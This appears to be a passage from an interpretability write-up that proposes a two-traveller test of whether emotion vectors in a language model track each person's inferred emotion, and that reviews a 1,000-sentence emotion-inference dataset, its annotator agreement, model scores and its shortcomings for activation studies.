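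### One flight and two travellers

The last design puts both travellers in one text. Nadia's father is in Lisbon and Omar's is in Dublin, the airline cancels their flight, and a clerk then hands each of them a form. Both travellers experience the same event, so if the "desperate" vector is more active at Nadia's name and the "relieved" vector is more active at Omar's, the vectors can't represent only the event. Half the texts should swap the names, and half should reverse the order in which the clerk reaches them. Claude retrieved each person's emotion from earlier texts that stated it outright, but here the model would have to infer it. The travellers' circumstances still differ, so a model might retrieve a circumstance such as "stuck" for Nadia rather than the emotion "desperate".

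Bommana, Saim and Jiang (2026) published 1,000 sentences of this kind, without emotion words, in *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*. In one, a door wedge catches with a thump. The daughter inside knows the door will stay shut, while her mother in the hallway thinks somebody is forcing it. Two annotators agreed on the emotion in 84% of the positive cases and 89% of the negative ones. The annotators scored 93.0 on a measure that averages accuracy over the ten emotions, and the best of seven language models, GPT-5.5, scored 67.3.

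These tests examined the models' answers, and researchers would need to make some changes to the sentences before using them to study activations. Every scene pairs a positive emotion with a negative one, so the set can't be used to separate fear from anger over the same event. In some scenes the two people also get different outcomes, as when one wins a raffle and the other comes second. Relief, which the flight example depends on, was GPT-5.5's most common wrong answer, and only 42% of the cases it labelled as relief were correct. The activation at a person's name can't reflect circumstances that the sentence mentions later, so each scene would need a neutral closing sentence that names both people again.
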